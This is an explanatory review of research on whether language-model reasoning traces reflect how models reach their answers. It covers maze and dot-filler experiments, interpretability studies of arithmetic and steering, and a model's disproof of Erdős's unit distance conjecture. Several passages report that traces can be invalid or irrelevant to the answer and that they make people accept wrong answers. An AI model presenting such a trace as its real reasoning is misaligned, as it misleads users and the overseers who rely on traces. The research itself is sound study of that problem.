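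| Training mazes | Training traces | Wilson mazes | Random walls | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 0.2 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did at least as well as those trained on correct traces and far better than the one trained without traces. The extra tokens helped even though their content was irrelevant. The gap between swapped and correct traces was large on random walls, possibly because a model trained on correct traces learns to rely on them and can be misled by a mistake in a long search, while a model trained on swapped traces learns that it can ignore what it writes.

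Reinforcement learning didn't restore the link between trace and answer. After GRPO training, the model trained on correct traces from random-wall mazes solved 89.1% of those mazes, but the share of its right answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. One illegal operation invalidates a whole trace, so an invalid trace may still be mostly right. For the model trained on Wilson mazes, about 98% of right answers on Wilson mazes had a valid trace both before and after GRPO.

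The swapped traces worked in models that each learned one task in one rigid format, from training data that always included the correct path. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, accuracy dropped when only some traces were swapped and recovered when nearly all were. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the traces' consistency matters more than their correctness.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on ordinary text, and describe the results as largely consistent with the others. They caution that these results are harder to interpret because nobody outside Alibaba knows what the model's earlier training contained.

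### Dots in place of words

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), a paper from New York University, goes further. It reports that suitably trained transformers could use a string of meaningless dots in place of written steps.

Fifty dots after a question give the model fifty more positions at which to compute before it answers. But because the dots are all the same, they can't record intermediate results for later steps, as words can. Dots therefore suit problems whose parts can be computed in parallel.

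The models also had to learn to use the dots, and they often failed to. In one experiment, the training mixed dots with written traces whose steps were adapted to each problem. On inputs of length 12 and 14, the models did no better with dots than the baseline. One model did well at length 10, but it still scored 93.0% with only a tenth of the dots, so it was making little use of them.

Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that filler dots didn't help the large models they prompted, but some newer models benefit a little from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tests DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on short problems that need one or two intermediate results, using prompts that include five examples with filler. When the models had to recall two numerical facts and add them, 50 dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting up to 50 raised Kimi's from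 27.3% to 35.6%. On a puzzle about letter positions, filler raised DeepSeek's score from 61% to 70%.

Filler placed before the question had no benefit. This fits the explanation, because each position can draw only on earlier text, so computation at positions before the question can't use it. The gains show that large models can do some hidden computation on two-step problems, but they are too small to suggest that dots could replace a long trace on a competition problem.

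### Traces as aids to memory

Kambhampati, who leads the Arizona State group, has a hypothesis that would explain many of these results. He told Quanta Magazine that a reasoning model does "approximate retrieval" from its training text, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a trace works like mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory. Related words may help even if they don't describe a method, as long as they make the model more likely to assemble something that resembles a good solution from pieces it has seen. He also doubts that a language model would describe its steps before giving a solution, because describing them is harder than guessing the solution.

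Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, which they presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, put a version of this idea more formally. For a task T, some added text A may make the model more likely to succeed:

P(success, given T and A) > P(success, given T alone)

Training then teaches the model to produce a helpful A for each task by itself. The inequality can hold even if A makes no sense to a person. The paper presents this as a speculative research direction.

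Kambhampati and colleagues mainly argue that researchers should stop calling traces "thoughts" and stop using them as a reason to trust an answer. They accept that traces improve accuracy, and they don't object to studies of how the text helps the model. They say some passages may be readable as reasoning, but that users can't depend on this.

Besides the maze experiments, the group describes question-answering experiments in which Llama and Qwen models trained on incorrect traces with correct answers outperformed those trained on correct traces. In another of its studies, people who saw a trace were more likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw only the answer.

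One of their examples, that DeepSeek lost accuracy when it trained for readable traces, is weaker than they suggest. The first stage of that training did produce a worse model than R1-Zero, but the finished R1 wrote readable traces and scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on the AIME.

Extra computation explains the results with dots and swapped traces better than the retrieval hypothesis does, because a dot is a poor cue for retrieving anything and the search record of an unrelated maze contains no information about the right path. The retrieval hypothesis fits the planning sentences well, since a line such as "convert it to decimal first" could prompt the model to retrieve a familiar routine.

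Steps whose exact numbers matter are harder to explain as reminders. Changing a number by 3 leaves the topic and wording almost the same, so a reminder should work nearly as well. Yet in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, 2.3% of steps on AIME problems scored above 0.7 on Zhao and colleagues' measure. Some of these are probably late sentences that state the answer, which the model only has to copy. But if changing an intermediate result changes the answer, the model must be using the number itself.

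The text can also be useful to models that didn't write it. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models the opening parts of traces from 12 reasoning models and recorded how often the small models then answered correctly. The ranking of the 12 models was almost the same for both small models, and it usually changed little when the researchers left out the parts that already contained the answer. Some traces therefore seem to contain more reusable content than others. The traces of gpt-oss-120b, the most accurate of the 12, ranked second to last, perhaps because it skips steps that a weaker model needs.

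### Small models, spare steps and hard problems

Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that failures in small open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones. The maze models were never trained on ordinary text, and they could learn to ignore a trace because their task had one fixed form. A large model has been trained on millions of texts in which the steps lead to the conclusion, so it may be less likely to ignore them. But the similar results for Qwen3-8B are some evidence against this, and Zhao and colleagues found many low-scoring steps even in models with over 100 billion weights.

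Another objection is that redundant steps can still be relevant. If a model works out the same total in two ways, deleting either calculation leaves the answer unchanged, but deleting both may ruin it. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully account for such cases, and Zhao and colleagues' second test accounts for them only partly. Some steps with little effect may also be a sign of good reasoning, because a model that finds a mistake should stop using it. This happened with most of the wrong steps that Lee and colleagues mapped.

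Hard problems may also need the text of the trace even if easy ones don't. For example, small transformers could solve the cup problem only when they could read back their intermediate results. The two-step problems on which dots helped are much easier, and a large model can solve some of them without any trace.

For ordinary mathematics, the evidence is less direct. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model solved only some of the time, and on these problems a single sentence could change the likely answer. They also left out everything the model wrote after it had settled on an answer, meaning that more than 98% of new attempts agreed. On an easy problem, the model would presumably settle early, and much of the trace would come after that point.

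But even on hard problems, few individual steps have much effect on the answer. On the AIME, only 6.4% of the distilled Qwen model's steps scored above 0.3. A model may need to write a trace to solve a problem even if few of the steps in it make much difference individually.

### Hidden computation and the three accounts

When the written steps don't produce the answer, something inside the network does, and it could be either a general method or a collection of heuristics. Two of the maze models never wrote a valid trace, and they help distinguish these possibilities. All the mazes have the same rules, so a general path-finding method should work on every kind. After GRPO training, the model that had learned from swapped traces on Wilson mazes solved 99.5% of new Wilson mazes but only 0.4% of mazes with random walls, so its hidden computation seems to have depended on the kind of maze. The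 model trained on mazes with random walls solved 98.5% of that kind and 69.0% of Wilson mazes, so it had learned something considerably more general.

Training on valid traces did not guarantee a general method either. The model trained on correct traces from Wilson mazes also failed on mazes with randomly placed walls. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a maze model that failed even on grids with no walls between the start and the goal, where A* needs very little search. It often wrote extremely long traces on these grids, sometimes until it ran out of space. The model had learned the format of A* traces but not a search procedure that worked on the simplest case.

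The results for planning and backtracking favour the orchestration account in the distilled models that Bogdan and colleagues tested, although resampling mainly detects choices. The models that did not act on their own correct checks also fit this account, because they had the skill but did not use it. Low-scoring steps fit chained heuristics if the text served only as a cue, but a sound procedure that checks its work would also produce many steps whose removal wouldn't change the answer. Changing a model's trace also won't reveal a general procedure that the model carries out entirely within its layers.

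## What changes inside the network

Some researchers look inside the network for procedures that a trace doesn't show. They record the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer computes for each token, and alter some of them to see how the output changes.

### Arithmetic by pattern detectors

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps. The models were Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3, and none had reasoning training. They ran each model on one prompt, replaced the activations of one part of the network with those from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far this moved the model from the first prompt's answer towards the second's.

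In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) brought the numbers and the operator together at the last position. Neurons (single units that each output one number) in the second half of the network then produced the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the sums right.

Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. For example, one responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made every number in that range a more likely answer. Others responded to particular digits, to odd or even numbers, or to two equal numbers. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into such types.

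An invented example shows how these detectors could add 47 and 85.

| What the detector responds to | Answers it makes more likely |
|---|---|
| A sum of roughly 125 to 140 | 125, 126, 127 … 140 |
| Last digits of 7 and 5 | 102, 112, 122, 132, 142 … |
| Two odd numbers | All even numbers |

Only 132 gets support from all three detectors. The detectors overlap, so the model would still produce 132 without the third one, but without the second it couldn't distinguish 132 from the other even numbers in the range. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that matched the type fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%. They attribute the remaining accuracy partly to the other types. The model made mistakes because its detectors gave the right answer slightly less support in total, not because it had too few detectors for the problem.

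Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", as opposed to an algorithm or a store of memorised sums. The contrast with an algorithm is less sharp than it sounds. A complete and precise set of detectors would add correctly throughout the range it covers, because a range narrower than ten and a correct last digit always leave exactly one answer. Unlike column addition, such a set would not extend to longer numbers. The models read each number up to at least several hundred as a single token, and the researchers note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

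Later work found a more orderly mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) report in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve that rises as it turns. A number's position therefore reflects both its size and its place in a repeating cycle. On a cycle of ten, 47 is at position 7 and 85 is at position 5. Turning 7 steps and then another 5 ends at position 2, the last digit of their sum, 132. The researchers call this way of adding the "Clock" algorithm, and they could model the inputs to individual neurons with the same helices. A neuron that detects sums ending in 2 may be responding to one position on the clock, in which case the two studies describe the same mechanism at different levels.

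Researchers haven't settled on one description of how models do arithmetic. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier work into evidence for algorithms and evidence for heuristics, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still starts from Nikankin and colleagues' detectors. But all of this work concerns single steps, which a model could still combine into a general procedure. To study the effect of reasoning training, researchers have to compare a trained model with its base.

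### Steering a behaviour

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to make a behaviour more likely. They can get one for backtracking by averaging the activations where the model backtracks and subtracting the average over all text. If a layer had only three activations, with averages of (3, 1, 0) for backtracking and (1, 1, 1) overall, the vector would be (2, 0, −1).

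In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) made steering vectors for three models distilled from R1. Adding the vectors to the models' activations made them backtrack, express uncertainty and test examples more often on 50 new tasks, and subtracting the vectors had the opposite effect. These behaviours therefore correspond to fairly simple directions in the activations, but the experiment did not test whether the base models had the same directions.

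### Adding reasoning steps to a base model

In their later paper, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues tried to turn a base model into its reasoning-trained counterpart by steering it. They did this in three stages for nine pairs of models.

1. **Find the kinds of step.** They averaged the trained model's activations over each sentence of its traces. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds activations from a few entries in a learned list of directions, then sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories. A language model named each category after reading examples.
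2. **Learn a vector for each kind in the base model.** They ran the trained model's traces through the base model and found the places where the two models predicted different next tokens. They then adjusted the vectors until adding the right one made the base model more likely to predict the trained model's token.
3. **Let the trained model choose when to use them.** The resulting hybrid writes one token at a time. If both models predict the same token, it writes that token. If they disagree, the trained model's activations select a category, and the base model writes the next token with that category's vector added.

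Suppose the hybrid is solving the problem about pencils in packs of 12 and has just written "5 × 26 = 120". The base model would divide by 12 next, while the trained model would write "Wait". The trained model's activations match the category for checking, so the program adds the checking vector to the base model, which then has to do the check itself.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the base model, the hybrid and the trained model. Models whose names begin with ORZ come from Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project that applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 base models.

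| Trained model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 25.0 → 43.2 → 47.0 | 27.3 → 36.2 → 36.6 |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 71.5 → 90.7 → 93.4 | 63.9 → 75.7 → 87.6 |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5 → 95.5 → 97.2 | 61.1 → 81.8 → 95.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 45.6 → 44.0 → 94.3 | 32.3 → 33.1 → 94.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 69.4 → 78.4 → 97.6 | 61.0 → 66.4 → 97.5 |
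| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 69.7 → 77.9 → 97.9 | 60.9 → 66.3 → 98.3 |

The average recovery was about 76% of the gap for reinforcement learning and 11% for distillation, across four models of each kind. The 11% matches the average over the two tests in the table, but the figure is closer to 8% when a third set of competition problems is included. Recovery was about 20% for QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training.

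The hybrids based on reinforcement learning needed steering on only about 5% to 12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues also checked that the choice of vector and the position of steering mattered. For ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Choosing categories at random reduced this to 20% to 28%, and replacing the learned vectors with random ones made the hybrids worse than the base models. Steering at random positions recovered 28% for ORZ-32B and left ORZ-1.5B slightly worse than its base model.

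Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches "heuristics" for using steps the base model already has. They use the word to mean the rule for when to take a step, such as when to check a result. In the chained-heuristics account, a heuristic instead produces the content of a step, so their conclusion supports the orchestration account. The rule for timing could be general or a collection of narrow cues, and the experiment doesn't show which because the hybrid uses the whole rule.

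### How much help the base model gets

The hybrid needs both models running for every token, because even without steering it writes only tokens that the trained model also predicts. Its score therefore doesn't show what the base model could achieve with a few well-timed hints from a simple program.

Even so few interventions could in principle carry enough information to dictate correct answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue otherwise. If 6% of tokens are steered in a 500-token solution, the trained model makes 30 choices. With ten categories to choose from, these could carry about 100 bits, whereas a three-digit answer needs only about 10. But there is no sign that the trained model passes on answers this way, and vectors for broad types of step would be a clumsy means of doing it.

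A more serious problem is that good timing can depend on mathematical skill. In the pencil example, the trained model's useful contribution may be detecting that 120 is wrong. If the base model could do the check but would never have flagged a possible error, the trained model has learned more than a habit of checking. The experiment counts all such knowledge as knowing "when".

Some of the recovered gap may also have little to do with reasoning. The base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters scored about the same as each other on both GSM8K and MATH-500. If mathematical ability determined these scores, the larger model should have done clearly better. It may have drifted off topic or failed to finish its answers properly. A little steering could then raise its score a lot without helping it with any difficult step.

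All three tests were in mathematics, and all four models trained by reinforcement learning came from one project and were built on one family of base models. A mathematical version of Qwen2.5 could recite many MATH-500 problems, so steering might work partly by helping these models recall solutions they had memorized. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are biased towards mathematics, which makes the method hard to test on other subjects.

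On MATH-500, the smallest hybrid nearly matched its trained counterpart, but the hybrids with 7 and 32 billion weights recovered only 50% and 60% of the gap. The rest of the gap could come from new steps that reinforcement learning taught the larger models, or from existing steps that one fixed vector per category can't bring out.

Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge the same uncertainty about the low recovery for distilled models. Huan and colleagues found that imitation moved a model's activations further than reinforcement learning did, so a few vectors might fail to reproduce the larger change even if most of it were stylistic. Comparing ORZ-32B with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is still informative, because both started from the same base model and reached similar scores. Steering recovered 60% of the gap on MATH-500 for ORZ-32B and 15% for the distilled model.

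The steering method also needs a test on a model that definitely gained a new step from reinforcement learning. A model trained on Abdulsalam and colleagues' rewrite grammar would qualify, since its pretraining text contained no compressed rewrites. If steering closed most of the gap there too, high recovery wouldn't be good evidence that a model had the steps before reinforcement learning.

### A signal in the base model without the behaviour

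*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a base model already represents where a reasoning model would backtrack. It uses Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the distilled version for which Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid recovered almost nothing.

Ward and colleagues ran both models on the same traces, which the distilled model had generated. They computed a steering vector for each model from its activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

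Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as often as adding the distilled model's own vector did. Neither vector had this effect on the base model. The base model therefore had a usable signal at these points, but only the distilled model had learned to respond to it by backtracking. The vector didn't directly favour the word "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract that leads the distilled model to backtrack.

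This finding complicates the idea that distillation teaches entirely new steps, because the response, though new at least in this form, was built on something the base model already represented. It also fits imperfectly with the orchestration account, under which we would expect a base model to backtrack when prompted internally to do so. But the test counted only the words "wait" and "hmm", so it would have missed a base model that changed its approach without writing either.

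The result comes from one pair of models, and the direction is only part of the mechanism. The direction was active in much of the text, and the distilled model sometimes backtracked without it. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may combine several such signals, each a heuristic for when to backtrack. If so, narrow rules may determine when the model checks its work.

### A shared workspace for unspoken results

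Steering experiments study when a model takes a step. To carry out a general procedure, a model must also be able to pass the result of one step to many different operations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe machinery that does this. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key tests on other Claude models.

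For every word or word piece in the model's vocabulary, researchers calculated the direction in each layer's activations that, averaged over a thousand texts, made the model more likely to produce that word immediately or later. Only a couple of dozen of these directions are strongly active at any point in a text. Their corresponding words often describe something the model is working with but hasn't written. Together, the directions make up what the researchers call the J-space.

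One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" became active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 problems of this kind, replacing the intermediate result made the corresponding new answer the most likely one 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

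The same exchange could also affect different operations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, such exchanges worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a way their method can't read well.

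The method did pick up the intermediate results in one longer calculation. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49 without writing any steps. The number 21 became the most active in the J-space about 71% of the way through the network, followed by 42 a little later and 49 near the end. Pattern detectors may still have produced the result of each step, but the model carried out the steps in the right order and passed each result to the next.

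The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes share information through a common channel. Anthropic invited experts to comment on the work, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop a version of the theory.

Much of what the model does bypasses this workspace. The researchers changed "Spanish" to "French" there while the model was working with a Spanish passage. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Suppressing the most active directions at each position barely affected performance on simple classification and multiple-choice questions, but heavy suppression reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero.

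The written trace seems to serve part of the workspace's function. Under the same suppression, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on GSM8K when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues explain that text can hold results the model would otherwise have to keep internally. This agrees with the theory of how traces compensate for a network's limited depth.

These results count against the strongest form of the chained-heuristics account, in which every rule works only with the content it was learned on. A model that can look up the capital, language or continent of whatever country is in its workspace has separated the operation from its content. But each operation may still be a lookup of remembered facts, and combining two or three lookups falls far short of a general method of proof. The exchanges also failed in many trials, either because the method finds only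 concepts with single-token names or because the model's operations are less general than the successful trials suggest.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the workspace already exists in a base model, so later training, including reinforcement learning, isn't needed to create it. They compared base and finished models but didn't isolate the effect of training on reasoning problems. In one comparison, they told both models not to think about a topic while copying a sentence. The topic usually became active anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also became active in 93% of the finished model's trials, compared with 17% of the base model's. Later training may therefore strengthen a model's monitoring of its own work, which would help it decide when to check. The researchers call this interpretation tentative because the instruction alone might have activated the words.

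### Which account fits which models

For models trained only by reinforcement learning, the internal evidence favours the orchestration account, at least in mathematics and for Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion weights. Steering with a few vectors recovered so much of the gap that most of the improvement must come from steps the base model could already be made to take. The evidence is strongest for school problems and small models, so larger models may still learn new steps for competition problems.

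Distilled models fit the account less well. They seem to learn new responses from their teachers, partly by linking them to signals the base model already had. It is unclear whether these responses amount to general procedures, because a model can learn to backtrack at the right moments in problems like its teacher's and still backtrack badly in other kinds of problems.

Most commercial reasoning models probably resemble QwQ-32B more than the ORZ models, since their developers often combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Steering recovered little of QwQ's gap, so the 76% figure shouldn't be applied to commercial models. There is good evidence that the Claude models have machinery that can apply different operations to the same content, but it comes from pretraining and can support only short reasoning unless the model writes out its steps. Nobody has yet shown how reinforcement learning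 changes the way models use that machinery during a long trace.

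## Results on open mathematical problems

A model can't have memorized the complete solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Unsolved problems therefore avoid the worst weakness of tests such as MATH-500, many of whose problems Qwen2.5-Math could recite. But the training text may have contained every idea that a solution needs, so a model that succeeds may have combined known ideas rather than found new ones.

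A problem listed as open may also have been solved already. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price posted what they believed was the first solution by a language model, without human help, to an open problem posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), another user pointed out within hours that Erdős had solved the problem himself in 1977. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its Gemini model on 700 of Erdős's conjectures that a public database listed as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

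### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had settled the question, which is one of his best known.

Placing n points one unit apart along a line gives n − 1 pairs at distance 1, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that points several places apart are at distance 1. In a grid whose neighbouring points are one unit apart, a step of length √65 can go 8 places across and 1 up, or 7 across and 4 up. With reflections and swaps of the two directions, there are 16 such steps. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes each of these steps one unit long, so most points in a large grid have 16 others at distance 1, which makes about 8n pairs.

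The 16 steps come from factorization. Mathematicians can write the grid point a places across and b up as a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Numbers of this form, with a and b whole, are the Gaussian integers. Among them, 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 splits into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each pair gives a step of length √65:

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i  
(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

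Each further prime that splits like this doubles the number of steps but also makes them longer, so the grid has to be larger to contain them. The primes keep getting bigger, so each doubling requires a larger increase in the size of the grid than the last. Erdős's construction gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, and C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. OpenAI's model disproved this by finding, for infinitely many values of n, arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

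### Larger number systems

The model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. A number field consists of the ordinary fractions plus certain extra numbers, such as √5 or i, and every number you can make from them by arithmetic. Its degree measures how much larger it is than the fractions. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), by nine outside mathematicians, gives a simplified proof that needs only one prime, such as 101. This version uses fields of degree 2f, where 101 splits into 2f factors, or f pairs, rather than the two factors it has among the Gaussian integers. Each pair offers a choice, so the number of possible steps of length 1 grows exponentially with f.

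The whole numbers of such a field form a lattice, a regular pattern of points, in f planes at once. The proof takes the lattice points inside a bounded region and projects them onto one of the planes. In these fields, a step of length 1 in one plane has length 1 in all of them, so it can't move a point far outside the region.

The number of points also grows exponentially with f, so the exponent does not shrink toward zero as f grows. As an invented example, suppose there are n = 1,000^f points and each has 2^f others at distance 1, not counting steps that leave the region. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each point has about n^0.1 others at distance 1, however large f is.

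Larger fields could also cancel the gain, because their lattices may be sparser and their numbers may factor less neatly. The proof avoids this by using infinite class field towers, which are endless sequences of fields in which both problems stay limited. Golod and Shafarevich had already proved that such towers exist.

The improvement is tiny. The simplified proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin of Princeton University, one of the nine mathematicians, then raised it to 1.014114, as Senger (2026) notes in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*. Even with Sawin's exponent, the extra factor of n^0.014114 doesn't reach 10 until n has 71 digits. The best proven upper limit is still a constant times n^(4/3), so the exact answer remains unknown.

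### What outsiders could check

OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model. The company says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics, aim it at this problem, or give it a scaffold (software that directs a search through proof strategies). The model received the question as part of a test on a collection of Erdős problems. According to Alon and colleagues, it generated the mathematics in one shot, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to improve the writing.

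The proof is very likely correct. The nine mathematicians checked it, and *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. That version has 14,831 lines and assumes two results from earlier papers. An independent Lean version of about 33,000 lines assumes the same two results.

Outsiders know much less about how the model found the proof. OpenAI published only an abridged reasoning trace, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that no external expert saw the original output. The number theorist Arul Shankar writes that the model spent most of the trace he read trying to build a counterexample. It went through many ideas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. It looks as if the model could recognise a promising idea, but abridging the trace could also have made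 the search look more orderly than it was.

The model may also have been trained extensively on mathematics, even though it is "general-purpose". OpenAI hasn't disclosed the training data, and RLVR often uses mathematics problems.

After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of test-time compute. Its announcement gives the results only in a chart. Frequent success would suggest that the models find the idea dependably, while rare success would look more like the lucky attempts that raise pass@k. OpenAI chose this problem because a model had already solved it, so the rates can't be typical of open problems.

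### Why mathematicians had missed it

Most people who worked on the problem believed Erdős and tried to prove him right. Those who looked for a counterexample had little encouragement. Sawin explains that the natural first attempt is to replace the Gaussian integers with one larger field and let the region grow. This gives Erdős's old bound again for any choice of field, so nothing suggests that a sequence of ever larger fields would help.

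Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had tried to build a counterexample from a family of fields of bounded degree. He thought of increasing the degree, but considered that approach daunting and prone to failure. He thinks AI systems may have an advantage because they can pursue such difficult approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard University believes the experts who studied the proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one.

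Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. One hint here is to look for a counterexample. Another, which Sawin suggested to him, is to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. If the hints take k bits, someone without them could try all 2^k possibilities. Ten bits would mean about a thousand possibilities, and 30 bits about a billion.

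Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof could be found with fairly short hints, because much of it was already in the literature. If so, a model with wide knowledge and plenty of compute could find it without having better judgement than a human mathematician. He calls this wild speculation. The length of the hints also doesn't account for the work of following them, and here the model had to do a difficult calculation in algebraic number theory to check whether the idea worked.

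### Examples, counterexamples and a sense of direction

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten more results from an internal version of its Astra model. One was the first example of a non-sofic group, roughly a system of symmetries that rearrangements of finite sets cannot approximate. Another was that, if every pair of points in a network is joined by a line in one of k colours, the number of points needed to force a triangle of a single colour grows faster than exponentially with k.

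A few days later, Gowers observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) that nearly all of the most famous results by language models were examples or counterexamples, including the unit distance result and the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture. Models also prove difficult theorems, but he considers the strongest of these proofs less impressive than the strongest counterexamples.

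He thinks this is because language models know a great deal of mathematics and can keep trying after many failed attempts. He doesn't think the logical form of a problem explains it, since almost any statement can be rephrased as a claim that something exists, and proving a theorem often involves finding an intermediate statement with the right properties. Some ways of finding examples suit the models' strengths, such as trying standard objects one after another or picking one at random, but others, such as repeatedly repairing a failed guess, require a sense of whether one is making progress.

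Gowers calls this sense a "nose" and doubts that models have it to the same degree as experienced mathematicians. When he discusses open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often proposes approaches that seem less promising once he thinks about them. It also tends to write that it has reduced a problem to a narrower question, sometimes five times in a row without visible progress.

Published proofs may not teach this sense well, because they leave out the failed attempts and the reasons for abandoning them. Reinforcement learning could teach some of it, since the model makes its own attempts. But rewarding only the final answer does little to train a model to abandon bad approaches early, so Gowers suggests also penalising it for exploring too many dead ends.

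### Known techniques and new theory

Sébastien Bubeck, who said the model reasons as a human would, also told Scientific American that it "did not invent something fundamentally new" but "executed like an amazing mathematician". He was claiming that the model used known methods skillfully, and most of the outside experts would agree.

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who checked the proof for OpenAI, says the model got lucky in finding a case where experts had missed something, though he suspects such cases aren't very rare. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős problems, thinks the proof taught mathematicians something about how far number theory reaches into geometry. He adds that it introduced none of the powerful new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. An essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean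 the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), makes the same distinction about current models in general, describing them as strong at searching and recombining ideas and weak at building deep new theory.

Recombination can still produce ideas that experts call original. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026), Gowers describes giving that model a question about sets of whole numbers and the sums their members can form. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had built suitable sets from sequences such as 1, 4, 16, 64, in which each number is four times the one before, so the numbers soon become enormous. The model instead took a set of much smaller numbers whose sums almost never coincide, then expanded the set to include four times each number. The new set has about half as many pairs in which one number is four times the other as Rajagopal's, but these were enough for the proof.

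Rajagopal writes that the idea is completely original as far as he can tell, and that he would have been proud to have it after a week or two of thought. The model found it in less than an hour. Its original step was to use basic sets from work published in 1938 and 1963 for a new purpose. The rest of its proof closely follows Rajagopal's own.

This resembles the results on small trained models, which combined familiar operations much more easily than they found new methods. The comparison is loose because researchers could list every operation in the small models' training, but nobody can list what a large model knows about number theory. "Recombination" is also broad enough to cover much of human mathematics, as Gowers points out.

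### How often models succeed

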